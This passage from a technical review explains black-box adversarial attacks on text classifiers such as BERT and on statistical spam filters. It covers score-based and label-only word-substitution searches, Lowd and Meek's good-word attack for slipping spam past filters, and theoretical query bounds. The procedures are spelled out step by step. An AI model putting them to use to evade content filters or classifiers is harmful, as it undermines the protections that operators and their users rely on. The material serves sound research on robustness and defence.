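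| MR | 78.0 → 2.8 (123) | 80.7 → 3.1 (126) | 86.0 → 11.5 (166) |
| AG News | 91.5 → 1.5 (228) | 91.3 → 3.8 (273) | 94.2 → 12.5 (357) |
| Yelp | 93.8 → 1.1 (487) | 96.0 → 2.1 (629) | 97.0 → 6.6 (827) |
| IMDB | 89.2 → 0.0 (524) | 89.8 → 0.3 (666) | 90.9 → 13.6 (1,134) |
| Fake news | 96.7 → 15.9 (3,367) | 94.0 → 16.4 (3,343) | 97.8 → 19.3 (4,403) |

BERT, then a new model, was somewhat harder to fool than the older networks and took more queries. The number of queries grew almost in proportion to the length of the text, at roughly two to eight per word. Fake news was the hardest dataset, because the attack could easily make a real article look fake to the classifier but had much more trouble making a fake one look real.

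The results also depend on how strictly the attack preserves the text's meaning. Without the sentence similarity check, TextFooler needed 884 queries per IMDB review instead of 1,134, and BERT's accuracy fell slightly further.

To see whether the ranking mattered, Jin and colleagues replaced words in random order while keeping the share of changed words the same. BERT's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when the words were ranked. In the comparison by Yoo and colleagues, random order usually came within five percentage points of ranking by deletion, probably because their attack could continue until it had tried every word. In a test on IMDB by Maheshwary and colleagues, random order succeeded almost as often as their own ranking (90.5% of reviews, compared with 96.4%) but changed more of the words (13.3%, compared with 7.5%). The ranking seems to matter most when the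 attacker has to leave most of the text unchanged.

### Finding the important words with fewer queries

BERT-Attack needed 454 queries per IMDB review, less than half as many as TextFooler. Both attacks use about 215 queries to rank the words, one for each word in a review of average length. Ranking therefore takes about a fifth of TextFooler's queries but nearly half of BERT-Attack's, and better replacements alone can't reduce the number of ranking queries. Savings also vary with the texts. On one of the two datasets of web requests in *WADBERT*, TextFooler needed more queries than two attacks that use language models, but on the other it needed fewer. *SEP-Attack* (2026) still names the number of queries as the main drawback of attacks that query the target.

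Ghosh and Rusert's BinarySelect ranks words with fewer queries by deleting half of the text at a time. In the invented review, the attacker sends the text once without its first ten words and once without its last ten. Deleting the first half, which contains "slow", "dull" and "flat", lowers the "negative" score more, so BinarySelect splits that half in two and repeats the test until a single word is left. For a text of n words this takes about 2 × log₂(n) queries, or ten for the 20-word review. To find the next word, BinarySelect reuses the scores it already has.

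On IMDB reviews, BinarySelect found a first word after 17 queries on average and ten words after 57, while deleting each word in turn took 231. But for 583 of 1,000 reviews, the word that mattered most when deleted alone was not among BinarySelect's first ten. This can happen because several mildly important words in one half can together outweigh the most important word in the other.

Ghosh and Rusert then used BinarySelect in an attack that could change up to 15 words. Against BERT on Yelp, the average number of queries fell from 222 to 150, but the attack was weaker, leaving BERT's accuracy at 52.6% instead of 47.2%. BinarySelect did not reduce the number of queries on AG News, where the texts are shorter.

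The saving also disappears when the attack can change any number of words. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) tested this in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, using IMDB reviews and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Successful attacks took 484 queries with BinarySelect and 425 with word-by-word ranking. Their own method first deletes whole sentences to find the most important one, then looks for the important words inside it. It needed 362 queries, 25% fewer than BinarySelect but only 15% fewer than word-by-word ranking, with almost the same success rate. Against the language model Llama 3, the sentence method needed at least 436 queries, slightly more than the 430 for word-by-word ranking.

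Maheshwary and colleagues got part of the ranking without querying the target. They trained a separate network that, in one pass, gives every word in the text an attention weight, which measures how much the word contributes to that network's own decision. To attack a classifier trained on IMDB, they trained the network on Yelp reviews, so the method depends on the two models relying on similar words.

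They combined the attention weights with a test of the synonyms, but avoided testing near-duplicates. For each word, they turned every version of the text with a synonym swapped in into a vector and used locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors into the same group. They then queried one text from each group. If the nine synonyms for "dull" fell into four groups, the attacker would need four queries instead of nine. A word's final score is its attention weight multiplied by the largest fall in confidence in these tests.

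Across all comparisons, the new method used 75% fewer queries on average and lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points. Much of the reduction in queries comes from comparisons with attacks that need very many, such as particle swarm optimisation, which used 81,351 queries per IMDB review against BERT. In the same setting, the new method cut the number of queries from 1,584 to 563 for PWWS, and by about a third for TextFooler, from 1,130 to 750.

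An attacker who has many texts to alter can also learn from earlier attempts. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, trained a small statistical model on all their previous queries, including the failed ones, to predict which words were worth changing. They also tried synonyms first in the direction in the embedding space that had lowered the score most. On IMDB, this reduced a TextFooler-style search from 1,134 queries per review to 404, with almost the same effect on BERT's accuracy. Most of the reduction came from better predictions of which words to change.

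### Bayesian optimisation

Lee and colleagues also learned from past queries, but only from those made while attacking the same text, and they gave up the fixed order. Their attack, BBA, uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good solutions when testing many candidates is impractical. BBA fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the results so far, then uses it to predict how much damage any untested text would do and how uncertain that prediction is.

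The predictions rest on a measure of how similar two texts s and s′ are:

K(s, s′) = σ² × ∏ exp(−[w_i ≠ w′_i] / β_i)

The bracket is 1 if the two texts have different words at position i and 0 if they have the same word, and σ² sets the overall scale. The larger β_i is, the less that position matters. If β is 10 for "camera", two texts that differ only in that word have a similarity of exp(−0.1), or about 0.90 of the maximum, so the score of one is a good guide to the score of the other. If β is 0.5 for "dull", the similarity is only about 0.14 of the maximum. BBA estimates the β values from the queries and updates them during the attack, so its estimates of which words matter improve.

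To choose what to send next, BBA calculates the expected improvement, the average amount by which a new text should beat the best one so far. This favours texts that the model predicts will do well and texts for which its predictions are uncertain. In the invented review, BBA could go back and replace "dreary" with "muted", which a search with a fixed order can't do.

Long texts have too many combinations for this to work directly, so BBA divides them into blocks and starts with the block whose deletion changes the score most. After finding an adversarial example, it uses more queries to look for one with fewer changes.

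Lee and colleagues compared BBA with earlier attacks on BERT, using the same replacements each time. They reran the earlier attacks, so the counts differ from those in the original papers.

| Dataset and earlier attack | Success rate, earlier attack | Success rate, BBA | Queries, earlier attack | Queries, BBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, PWWS | 57.1% | 77.4% | 367 | 217 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 84.7% | 96.0% | 346 | 154 |
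| IMDB, PWWS | 97.6% | 99.6% | 1,672 | 449 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 99.1% | 99.6% | 712 | 339 |
| IMDB, particle swarm | 100% | 100% | 113,343 | 352 |

BBA succeeded at least as often in every row and used fewer queries. It also beat the hashing method of Maheshwary and colleagues, using 372 queries instead of 557 on IMDB when both used the replacements from PWWS. After BBA succeeds, it makes more queries to reduce the number of changes. In the comparison with PWWS on AG News, the search itself took 124 queries, and this reduction took most of the rest.

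BBA needs more computation on the attacker's side, because fitting the Gaussian process becomes much slower as the number of past queries grows. BBA limits this slowdown by using only a selection of those queries. It still found adversarial examples sooner than PWWS against a large transformer on Yelp, since each query to such a model also takes time.

### Searching through paraphrases

Scores can also guide changes to whole sentences. The paraphrasing attack by Moraffah and Liu uses an autoencoder, in which one network turns a sentence into a list of numbers and another turns such lists back into sentences. The attacker shifts the numbers slightly in many random directions, turns each result into a sentence and queries the target with it. The attacker then uses the shifts that lowered the score most to choose the next direction.

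Attackers approximate gradients for image classifiers in a similar way. The method works on a text service because the autoencoder first turns the shifted numbers into ordinary sentences. It requires confidence scores because most of these small shifts don't change the label.

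## How does the search work when the classifier returns only a label?

An attacker who sees only labels cannot tell whether a change helped until the label flips. Most label-only attacks therefore change words at random until the classifier makes a mistake, then undo as many of the changes as they can while keeping the text misclassified.

### How much one label reveals

A classifier with K categories can give K different answers, so one answer carries at most log₂ K bits of information. That is one bit for a film-review classifier, two for AG News, which has four topics, and about 3.3 for Yahoo, which has ten. A score rounded to two decimal places can carry up to 6.7 bits.

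Most labels carry less than the maximum, because the attacker can guess them in advance. If a change flips the label of a two-category classifier with probability p, the answer carries on average:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When the attacker learns only whether a change flipped the label, each query yields an average of one bit of information if half of the changes flip it, 0.29 bits if one in 20 does, and zero if none do.

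In the 20-word review from the previous section, "dull" ranked first because deleting it lowered the score the most. With labels alone, the attacker gets "negative" whether it deletes "dull", "camera" or "the", so the 20 ranking queries leave all 20 words tied. The attacker can't compare replacements either, since "dreary" (0.74) and "muted" (0.80) both return "negative". The score-based search flipped the label within 48 queries, but with labels alone the first 39 would all have returned the same result.

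*TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) works with labels alone by testing parts of a text. The attack sends each sentence to the classifier separately and sets aside those whose label differs from that of the whole text. It then adds the other sentences to this group, first singly, then in pairs and so on, to find which ones bring the original label back. When it later tries synonyms, it keeps one that changes the label of the whole text or, failing that, of the sentence or group that contains it. A single swap is more likely to change the label of a sentence or mixed group, because these are often closer than the whole text to the point where the label changes.

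The attack lowered the accuracy of every classifier tested by more than 50 percentage points. But the number of sentence combinations can double with each extra sentence, and the method is of little use on one-sentence reviews.

### Starting from a heavily altered text

The more common solution is to get past the flip first. In the invented review, the attacker could replace random words with random synonyms and send the text after each change:

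| Step | Labels returned | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|
| Send the original | "negative" | 1 |
| Replace "plot", "flat", "music", "slow" and "dull", one after another | "negative" four times, then "positive" | 6 |
| Put back one original word at a time, with the other four still changed | "positive" for "plot", "music" and "slow"; "negative" for "flat" and "dull" | 11 |
| Put back "plot", "music" and "slow" for good, one after another | "positive" each time | 14 |

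The two remaining changes are "subdued" for "flat" and "muted" for "dull". The greedy search missed this pair even though it had access to the scores. The attacker found it partly by luck, because "muted" is only one of nine synonyms for "dull". If the attacker had drawn "dreary" instead, the label would have flipped only if "slow" was changed too, leaving three changes.

The attacker learns which words matter in the third step. Three of the classifier's five answers in that step were "positive" and two were "negative", so an answer gave 0.97 bits of information on average. Deleting single words from the original text revealed nothing. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) bases an attack on this difference. The attack swaps words in a text that already fools the classifier, records which swaps change the label, and uses this record to decide which words to work on next.

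### A genetic search for the closest adversarial example

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, combined this kind of start with a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues kept the versions that most lowered the classifier's confidence. Without scores, the search needs something else to improve, so this one looks for the text most similar in meaning to the original that still gets the wrong label. The attacker can compute similarity without querying the target. The attack works as follows:

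1. The attacker picks 30% of the words at random and replaces them one by one with random synonyms of the same part of speech, chosen from the 50 closest. The replacement stops when the label flips. If it never flips, the attack fails.
2. The attacker tests each original word separately to see whether the text still fools the classifier with that word restored. The words that pass go back in order of how much they improve the similarity, until the label would return to the correct one.
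3. For each word that is still changed, the attacker tries the original again and then, if that fails, every synonym. The most similar text that keeps the wrong label joins the population, which holds up to 30 versions.
4. The algorithm combines two versions into children, as in the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, but favours the versions most similar to the original. It discards children that no longer fool the classifier or that are less similar to the original than the best version so far.
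5. Each remaining child has one of its changed words reworked as in step 3. Steps 4 and 5 repeat up to 100 times.

Against BERT, this attack did better than TextFooler, which uses the classifier's scores. It reduced accuracy on MR to 7.4% by changing 10.7% of the words, while TextFooler reduced it to 11.5% by changing 16.7%. On IMDB, accuracy fell to 1.1%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler. Labels are no more informative than scores, but TextFooler never undoes a change, while the genetic search revises its changes many times, and Maheshwary and colleagues set no query limit. Reworking one word can take about 50 queries, so a single round with 30 versions could take up to 1,500.

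On IMDB, the random start changed 20.1% of the words on average. Putting original words back reduced this to 6.0%, and the genetic search then reduced it to 3.1%. Without the restoration step, the genetic search ended at 4.2% and took at least five times as long.

### TextHoaxer and LeapAttack: estimating a direction

In *TextHoaxer*, Ye, Miao and colleagues replace the population with a single text that moves through the embedding space. They write the changes as a matrix P with one row for each word. Each row is the difference between the replacement's embedding and the original word's, so a row of zeros means the word is unchanged.

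To find out which way to move, the attacker adds a small random shift βU to P and turns the result back into words by picking the closest synonyms. Starting from the original text, the attacker puts these synonyms in, largest shift first, and stops as soon as the label flips. This gives a neighbouring adversarial example v′ to compare with the current one, x′. The estimated gradient for word i is:

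g_i = −[(Sim(x, v′) − Sim(x, x′)) / β] · u_i

If the random shift raises the similarity from 0.70 to 0.74, the search moves in that direction, and if the similarity falls to 0.66, the search moves in the opposite direction. Two penalties also pull the changes towards zero, one for the size of each shift and one for the number of changed words.

This gradient measures how the similarity to the original changes, unlike the gradient that HotFlip uses. The attack queries the target only to check that a text still gets the wrong label.

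*LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also estimates directions from random samples, but first moves the text close to the decision boundary, where the label changes. It then switches back and forth between vectors and actual words, which is meant to make the estimates more accurate.

The TextHoaxer study tested several score-based attacks using only labels, after the same random start. Against BERT on MR, TextFooler ended with 16.3% of the words changed, compared with 14.5% for the genetic search and 11.9% for TextHoaxer.

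### HQA-Attack: restoring more words and testing fewer synonyms

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, argue that the estimated directions are often wrong and waste queries. Their attack also begins with a random start, but then does the following:

1. It restores the original word that brings the text closest to the original in meaning while the label stays wrong. After every restoration it ranks the remaining words again, because each restored word affects how much the others matter. Earlier attacks ranked the words once per round.
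2. It draws a random order for the words that are still changed, favouring those whose replacements are already close to the original.
3. For each of these words, it sends the text with five random synonyms and keeps the one that gives the most similar text with the wrong label. This is the transition word.
4. It takes five synonyms of the transition word and computes how similar the text would be with each one. This uses no queries. With v̄ as the embedding of the transition word, v_j that of the j-th synonym, and s̄ and s_j the corresponding similarities, the direction to move in is:

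   u = Σ α_j (v_j − v̄), with α_j = (s_j − s̄) / Σ |s_l − s̄|

5. It picks the synonym that lies most nearly in this direction from the transition word and still gives the wrong label.
6. It goes back to the original text and inserts the new synonyms one at a time until the label flips, which may leave some of them unused. It then returns to step 1.

Liu and colleagues compared four attacks on BERT with 1,000 queries per text. The table shows the share of words changed.

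| Dataset | Genetic search | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 14.5% | 11.9% | 14.6% | 11.1% |
| AG News | 17.8% | 15.8% | 16.1% | 11.0% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 9.6% | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| IMDB | 5.6% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 3.6% |

All four attacks had the same success rate because they shared the random start, which determines whether an attack succeeds. The rest of the search only improves the text. The limit hurt the genetic search. Without a limit, it had changed 10.7% of the words on MR, although that earlier figure excludes texts with more than 25% of their words changed.

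Restoration again mattered most. Against a WordCNN on Yelp, the random start changed 38.6% of the words, while the full attack changed 6.3%. The attack changed 7.9% without the synonym search and 19.3% without restoration.

Restoring words one at a time can take many queries. With m changed words, the attack needs m queries if the first word it tries always works, but m(m + 1)/2 if it always has to go to the end of the list. A random start on a Yelp review changes about 59 words, so restoring them would take between about 59 and 1,770 queries.

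### LBA: choosing what to send with only 50 queries

In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for budgets as low as 50 queries, including those for the random start. They criticize earlier attacks for settling on one word at a time and not returning to it, which rules out some combinations. LBA can revisit any word changed at the start.

In each round, it picks one of these words at random and proposes a random synonym. Before sending the new text x′, it calculates how promising the text is:

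π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′, x)

A is higher if changes at that position have often been part of the adversarial examples found so far. Q combines similarity in meaning, the number of words restored, grammar and fluency, with half the weight on restored words. LBA compares π for the new text with π for the current one and corrects for similarity. It then accepts or rejects the proposal partly at random. It sends only accepted texts to the target, so a rejected proposal uses no query. Sometimes accepting an unpromising text keeps the search from getting stuck. The design follows Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly.

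In a test on MR, the classifier gave the wrong label to 28.8% of the accepted texts, compared with 21.8% when LBA ignored its record of earlier flips. At a rate of 28.8%, an answer from the classifier provides about 0.87 bits of information, three times as much as when one change in 20 flips the label.

The table shows the share of words changed in attacks on BERT with the smallest budget for each dataset.

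| Dataset | Queries | Success rate, all attacks | Genetic search | TextHoaxer | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 31.0% | 21.6% | 25.2% | 14.0% |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 25.4% | 33.7% | 14.3% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 34.2% | 17.2% | 23.7% | 8.2% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 22.9% | 14.1% | 17.9% | 4.2% |

The advantage shrinks as the budget grows. With 150 queries on MR, LBA changed 12.1% of the words and HQA-Attack 14.4%.

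With access to the scores and a limit of 50 queries, TextFooler succeeded on only 13.7% of MR sentences. It can use all 50 queries ranking the words and testing synonyms for a single word. A random start changes many words with few queries, so it can reach a wrong label sooner. But the resulting text is often poor, and TextFooler changed a smaller share of the words in its successful texts (11.4%) than LBA did.

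Many of the altered texts may not be adversarial examples. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label MR sentences altered by attacks using 100 queries per text. The volunteers gave the original label to 70.4% of the sentences altered by LBA and 62.8% to 67.5% of those altered by the other attacks. Ambiguous originals probably explain some of the disagreement. Still, a success rate above 90% includes many sentences whose meaning the attack may have changed for human readers too. In a similar test by Liu and colleagues, people gave the original label to between 82.6% and 87.4% of the sentences.

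### PivotAttack: searching outward from the original

*LimeAttack* (2023) argues that the random start limits both the success rate and the quality of the text, so it starts from the original instead. It estimates how important each word is with a simple local model of the classifier's behaviour. *PivotAttack* (2026) also starts from the original but looks for groups of words, because scoring words separately can miss those that matter only together.

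It looks for a pivot set, the smallest group of words that keeps the label in place when the attacker hides other words at random. For a set S, it estimates:

p_S = probability that the label stays the same when S stays and other words are masked at random

Suppose the attacker keeps "dull" in the invented review, masks other words at random ten times, and gets "negative" nine times. If the attacker keeps "camera" instead, the classifier returns "negative" six times. Each query returns only a label, but the random masking makes the labels vary, so the share of "negative" labels works as a rough score for each word. The attacker therefore has a reason to attack "dull" first.

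But the estimate is imprecise. With ten trials, a share of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.15, and ten trials for each of the 20 words would take 200 queries. PivotAttack saves queries by treating the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler deciding which slot machine to play next. It calculates a range of plausible values for each candidate and uses the next queries on those it can't yet tell apart. It adds the best word to the set and repeats the process until p_S is high enough or it has used its share of the budget.

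In one MR example, "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the attack first selected "great". That word alone did not keep the label stable enough, so the attack added "character". It then replaces the pivot words with synonyms and, among the replacements that work, selects the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original. If random masking at the start almost never changes the label, the attack stops immediately to save queries.

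With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack fooled BERT on 47.5% of MR sentences, compared with 41.3% for the best of seven other attacks. On Yelp, it tied at 9.7% with HyGloadAttack, which starts from a heavily altered text, but PivotAttack changed 1.0% of the words and HyGloadAttack changed 2.1%. On Amazon reviews, PivotAttack was slightly behind, at 15.5% compared with 16.3%.

These rates can't be compared directly with LBA's higher ones, because PivotAttack skips texts with too many changed words, while LBA counts every flip as a success. No published test has compared the two under the same limit on changed words.

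Finding the pivot words helped the attack less than its design suggests. When the study used randomly chosen words instead, the success rate against an LSTM fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp, so most of the attack's successes didn't depend on identifying the right words.

### OASIS: three attacks in a row

If different searches succeed on different texts, an attacker can run several of them in turn. In *OASIS*, Chen and colleagues looked for the best sequence of three attacks from a pool of seven label-only attacks, which allows 210 sequences. They thought it impractical to test them all and used a genetic search instead, although its settings (30 sequences over ten generations) allowed for at least as many tests.

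They ran this search once, on 100 MR sentences with BERT as the target, looking for a high success rate and few changed words. The chosen sequence was HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. VIWHard finds important words with a locally trained model and takes its replacements from a language model. Each attack starts again from the original text and can change at most 10% of its words. All three share the budget of 1,000 queries.

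Chen and colleagues then reused the sequence on other datasets and classifiers. Each cell gives the success rate of the best single attack from the pool, followed by the sequence's success rate.

| Classifier | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | 36.5% → 52.3% | 59.1% → 60.3% | 76.1% → 79.8% | 81.4% → 85.2% |
| LSTM | 29.6% → 38.7% | 42.2% → 42.5% | 62.2% → 66.1% | 81.4% → 89.3% |
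| DistilBERT | 43.8% → 44.8% | 32.5% → 36.8% | 55.6% → 61.2% | 73.9% → 75.1% |

Including the tests on a large language model, the gain ranged from 0.3 to 15.8 percentage points, with a median of 3.3. The largest gain was against the WordCNN on SST-2. On those texts, HQA-Attack alone succeeded 36.5% of the time, VIWHard 32.9% and TextHacker 22.4%, so VIWHard and TextHacker must have fooled the classifier on roughly another 16% of the texts that HQA-Attack missed.

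Combining the strongest attacks helped less, because they mostly succeeded on the same texts. Against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on SST-2, a sequence of the three best single attacks had a success rate of 40.1%, compared with 42.0% for the chosen sequence. On Yahoo it reached only 49.5%, although it began with HQA-Attack, which reached 55.8% alone. Adding attacks after HQA-Attack should not lower its success rate, and Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference, so gains of a point or less may mean little.

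A small difference in word choice can determine whether an attack succeeds. In one SST-2 sentence, HQA-Attack replaced a word with "smoothly" and VIWHard replaced the same word with "gently", but neither changed the label. The full sequence succeeded with "warmly".

Under the 10% limit, an attack may change only one word in a text of 10 to 19 words. With 50 synonyms per word, there are at most 950 such changes, so an attacker with 1,000 queries could test them all. If an attack misses a working change in such a text, the cause is the order of its search rather than the size of its budget. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a text has no adversarial example, and a published success rate is a lower bound on the share of texts that have one within the limits.

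Different search paths may explain only part of the gain. VIWHard uses a different set of replacements, so it can find texts the other attacks could not reach. Chance may also contribute, since HQA-Attack begins with random changes and might succeed on a second or third try. Chen and colleagues did not compare their sequence with three runs of HQA-Attack from different random starts.

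## How many queries does an attack need?

The attacks described so far used from 50 queries on a short film review to more than 100,000 on a long one. Much of that range comes from the search method, but some comes from the classifier. Simple spam filters are a good place to start because an attacker can work out how they weigh each word.

### Good words against spam filters

In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many harmless words a spammer has to add to a message to get it past a filter, and how many queries it takes to find those words. They trained two common types of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. The two types learn in different ways, but both end up with a list of weights and a threshold T. They block a message x if:

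Σ w_i x_i > T

Here x_i is 1 if the message contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, and w_i is the weight of that word. Words typical of spam have positive weights, and "good words", which are typical of legitimate mail, have negative ones.

Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. A good word with a weight of −0.05 covers 5% of that distance, so adding 20 such words gets half the blocked spam through.

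In a passive attack, the spammer guesses which words are good without testing them. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because many spammers were already padding their messages with random words. Common English words worked, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that are frequent in ordinary writing and rare in spam worked much better. The spammer needed 112 words against naive Bayes when choosing them with word counts from Reuters news articles, and 149 against maximum entropy with counts from old Usenet discussions.

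These two figures make the passive attack look slightly better than it is. The Reuters list was the best against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where it took 735 words, and the Usenet list was the worst against naive Bayes. A spammer who can't test the lists doesn't know which to use. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cited the study as showing that random or common words don't work against naive Bayes filters. That is fair for words chosen only because they are common, but comparing each word's frequency with its frequency in spam gave a far better list without any queries.

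In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages to an account behind the filter and checks which ones it blocks. Adding "meeting" to blatant spam reveals nothing, because the filter blocks the message with or without the word. The attack therefore begins by finding a message close to the threshold:

1. The spammer takes a legitimate message and a spam message. They remove words from the legitimate one that the spam doesn't contain, then add words from the spam, sending the message after each change.
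2. When the label flips to "spam", the spammer has two messages that differ by one word, one barely legitimate and one barely spam.
3. The spammer adds a dictionary word to the barely-spam message and sends it. If the label changes to "legitimate", the word is good. They repeat this with other words until the list is long enough.

A slower version looks for the best words instead of the first ones. It adds a spammy word to the barely-spam message, so that only good words that outweigh the spammy one can change the label. Repeating this with different spammy words separates the strongest good words from the rest.

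The table shows how many words it took to get half of the blocked spam through and how many queries it took to find those words.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, best list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Active, first good words | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Active, best good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

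The first few thousand queries helped most. Against naive Bayes, they cut the number of words needed by 53, and another 59,000 queries cut it by only 30 more. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate, missing 31% less spam, but it gave large negative weights to many words, which a spammer can find by testing words. This made it easier to fool than naive Bayes in an active attack, though it was slightly harder to fool with the best passive list.

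Whether 60,000 queries are too many depends on how often the spammer can use the result. A word has the same weight in every message, so the spammer can reuse one list of words in all of them. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

The list also goes out of date when the operator retrains the filter. In one test, adding good words cut the amount of spam that the maximum entropy filter blocked by more than 99%. After Lowd and Meek retrained it on messages altered in this way, it blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The spammer would then have to query the filter again to build a new list, although the test didn't include this step.

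A filter can also make this attack impossible, however many queries the spammer sends. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers with no negative weights, so adding a word could never lower the spam score. Adding words got no spam past their filter, even when the attacker knew all the weights. The filter has less information to work with, so it is usually somewhat less accurate, and a spammer can still delete or misspell the spammy words.

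### Which classifiers can an attacker reverse-engineer?

The good word attack finds a list of words that works, but not necessarily the smallest change that gets a particular message through. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek asked when an attacker can find that change, or one nearly as small, with a manageable number of queries.

Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and learns only the label of each message sent. A cost function a(x) measures how much worse a message x is for the attacker than the ideal one. For a spammer, it might count the words that differ from the original sales pitch. The lowest possible cost is:

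MAC = min a(x), over all x that the classifier labels legitimate

Lowd and Meek call a classifier "ACRE learnable" (short for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some method always finds a message with this lowest cost using polynomially many queries. The number of queries may grow like n² or n³, but not like 2ⁿ, where n is the number of features, such as the words the filter knows. This number may also grow with the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages. With 100 words, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. If the method only guarantees a cost within k times the lowest, the classifier is "ACRE k-learnable". The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the whole classifier in either case.

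Some classifiers are not learnable in this sense. One example is a filter that blocks every possible message except two. If the attacker starts with one of them and would prefer to send the other, the filter's labels don't help locate it, so the attacker has to guess or try an exponential number of messages.

Attackers do get hints from linear classifiers, such as the two spam filters, because each feature always pushes the score in the same direction by the same amount. If the features can take any value, the attacker can measure their relative weights one at a time. Starting near the threshold, they change one feature until the label flips, then narrow down the exact point by repeated halving. The lowest-cost way past the classifier is to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, so the attacker can get as close to the lowest cost as they like.

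Words are harder, because a message either contains a word or doesn't. Some weights are so small that they matter only in a message that is almost exactly at the threshold, and finding out whether such a message exists is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known. But the attacker can do without the exact weights. If every changed word costs the same, the following method always ends with at most twice the smallest possible number of changes:

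1. Start from the legitimate message and treat every difference from the ideal spam as a change.
2. Undo any change that the message doesn't need to get through.
3. Replace any two changes with a single new one if the message still gets through.
4. Repeat until neither step works.

Suppose the attacker has to lower the score by 10, and the current changes lower it by 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, or 12 in total. They can undo one of the 2s, which leaves 10. They can then replace the other two 2s with one word that lowers the score by 6, and the two 3s with one that lowers it by 5. The message now gets through with two changes instead of five. The attacker never sees these numbers and keeps each change that still gets the message through.

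The method can't stop while a message has more than twice as many changes as necessary. The strongest change in the best solution would then do more than the message's two weakest changes put together, so step 3 would find that the attacker could replace those two changes with the stronger one.

A polynomial number of queries can still be large. Lowd and Meek ran an improved version of the method 1,000 times on each of their spam filters, with a dictionary of 23,000 words. The median was 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy, and the worst run took almost 6.5 million. Using only the 1,000 most common words reduced the medians to 25,000 and 10,000, with slightly more changes per message. The results were closer to the optimum than the theory guarantees, at most 1.5 times the lowest cost. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against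 maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a pair of messages on either side of the threshold.

The proof doesn't cover neural networks such as BERT, where the effect of a word depends on the words around it. In the earlier film review example, "muted" worked better than "dreary" only when "subdued" was also present. A linear classifier gives each word the same weight in every message, so what an attacker learns about a word from one message is true in all of them.

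### A lower bound on the number of queries

Lowd and Meek showed that a certain number of queries is enough. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) looked for a lower bound, a number of queries below which no attack can succeed. Their results apply to continuous inputs, which an attacker can change by arbitrarily small amounts, and not to text.

In this setting, the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of the data, the correct label of every input and the learning algorithm. The attacker doesn't have the model, and doesn't know which examples the operator trained it on or the random choices made during training. An attacker who knew both could train an identical copy and would need no queries.

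The attacker may send up to q queries to the trained classifier f, each of which returns one of two labels. They then have to commit to a plan p, which says how to alter every possible input by a distance of at most ε. The adversarial risk AR(f, ε) is the share of inputs that some alteration of this size would turn into errors, and AR(f, p) is the share that the plan turns into errors. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker achieves:

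AR(f, p) ≥ ½ AR(f, ε)

with a probability of at least 99% over the random choice of training examples. In other words, the attacker has to do at least half as much damage as someone who knows the model exactly.

The main bound allows a general failure probability κ instead of 1%:

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / P)

P is the chance that the best plan chosen in advance, without any queries, would do this much damage to a newly trained model.

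The bound comes from counting the attacker's possible plans. If each query has two possible answers, q queries can produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and so lead to at most 2^q plans. Each plan works on at most a share P of the models that training might have produced, so together the plans work on at most a share 2^q × P. To succeed on a share 1 − κ of the models, the attacker therefore needs 2^q × P to be at least 1 − κ.

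If the best single plan works on one model in a million, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries. This minimum is low because each answer can halve the number of remaining possibilities. It becomes large only when training can produce an enormous variety of models with different weaknesses. A real attack may need far more queries than the minimum.

Głuch and Urbanke applied the bound to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. In their test problem, the two classes lie along two parallel lines. The classifier makes mistakes where one line happens to have a gap between its training examples, and finding one gap barely helps an attacker find others. The attacker therefore has to search everywhere, and the number of queries needed to do nearly as much damage as possible grows at least in proportion to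 the number of training examples.

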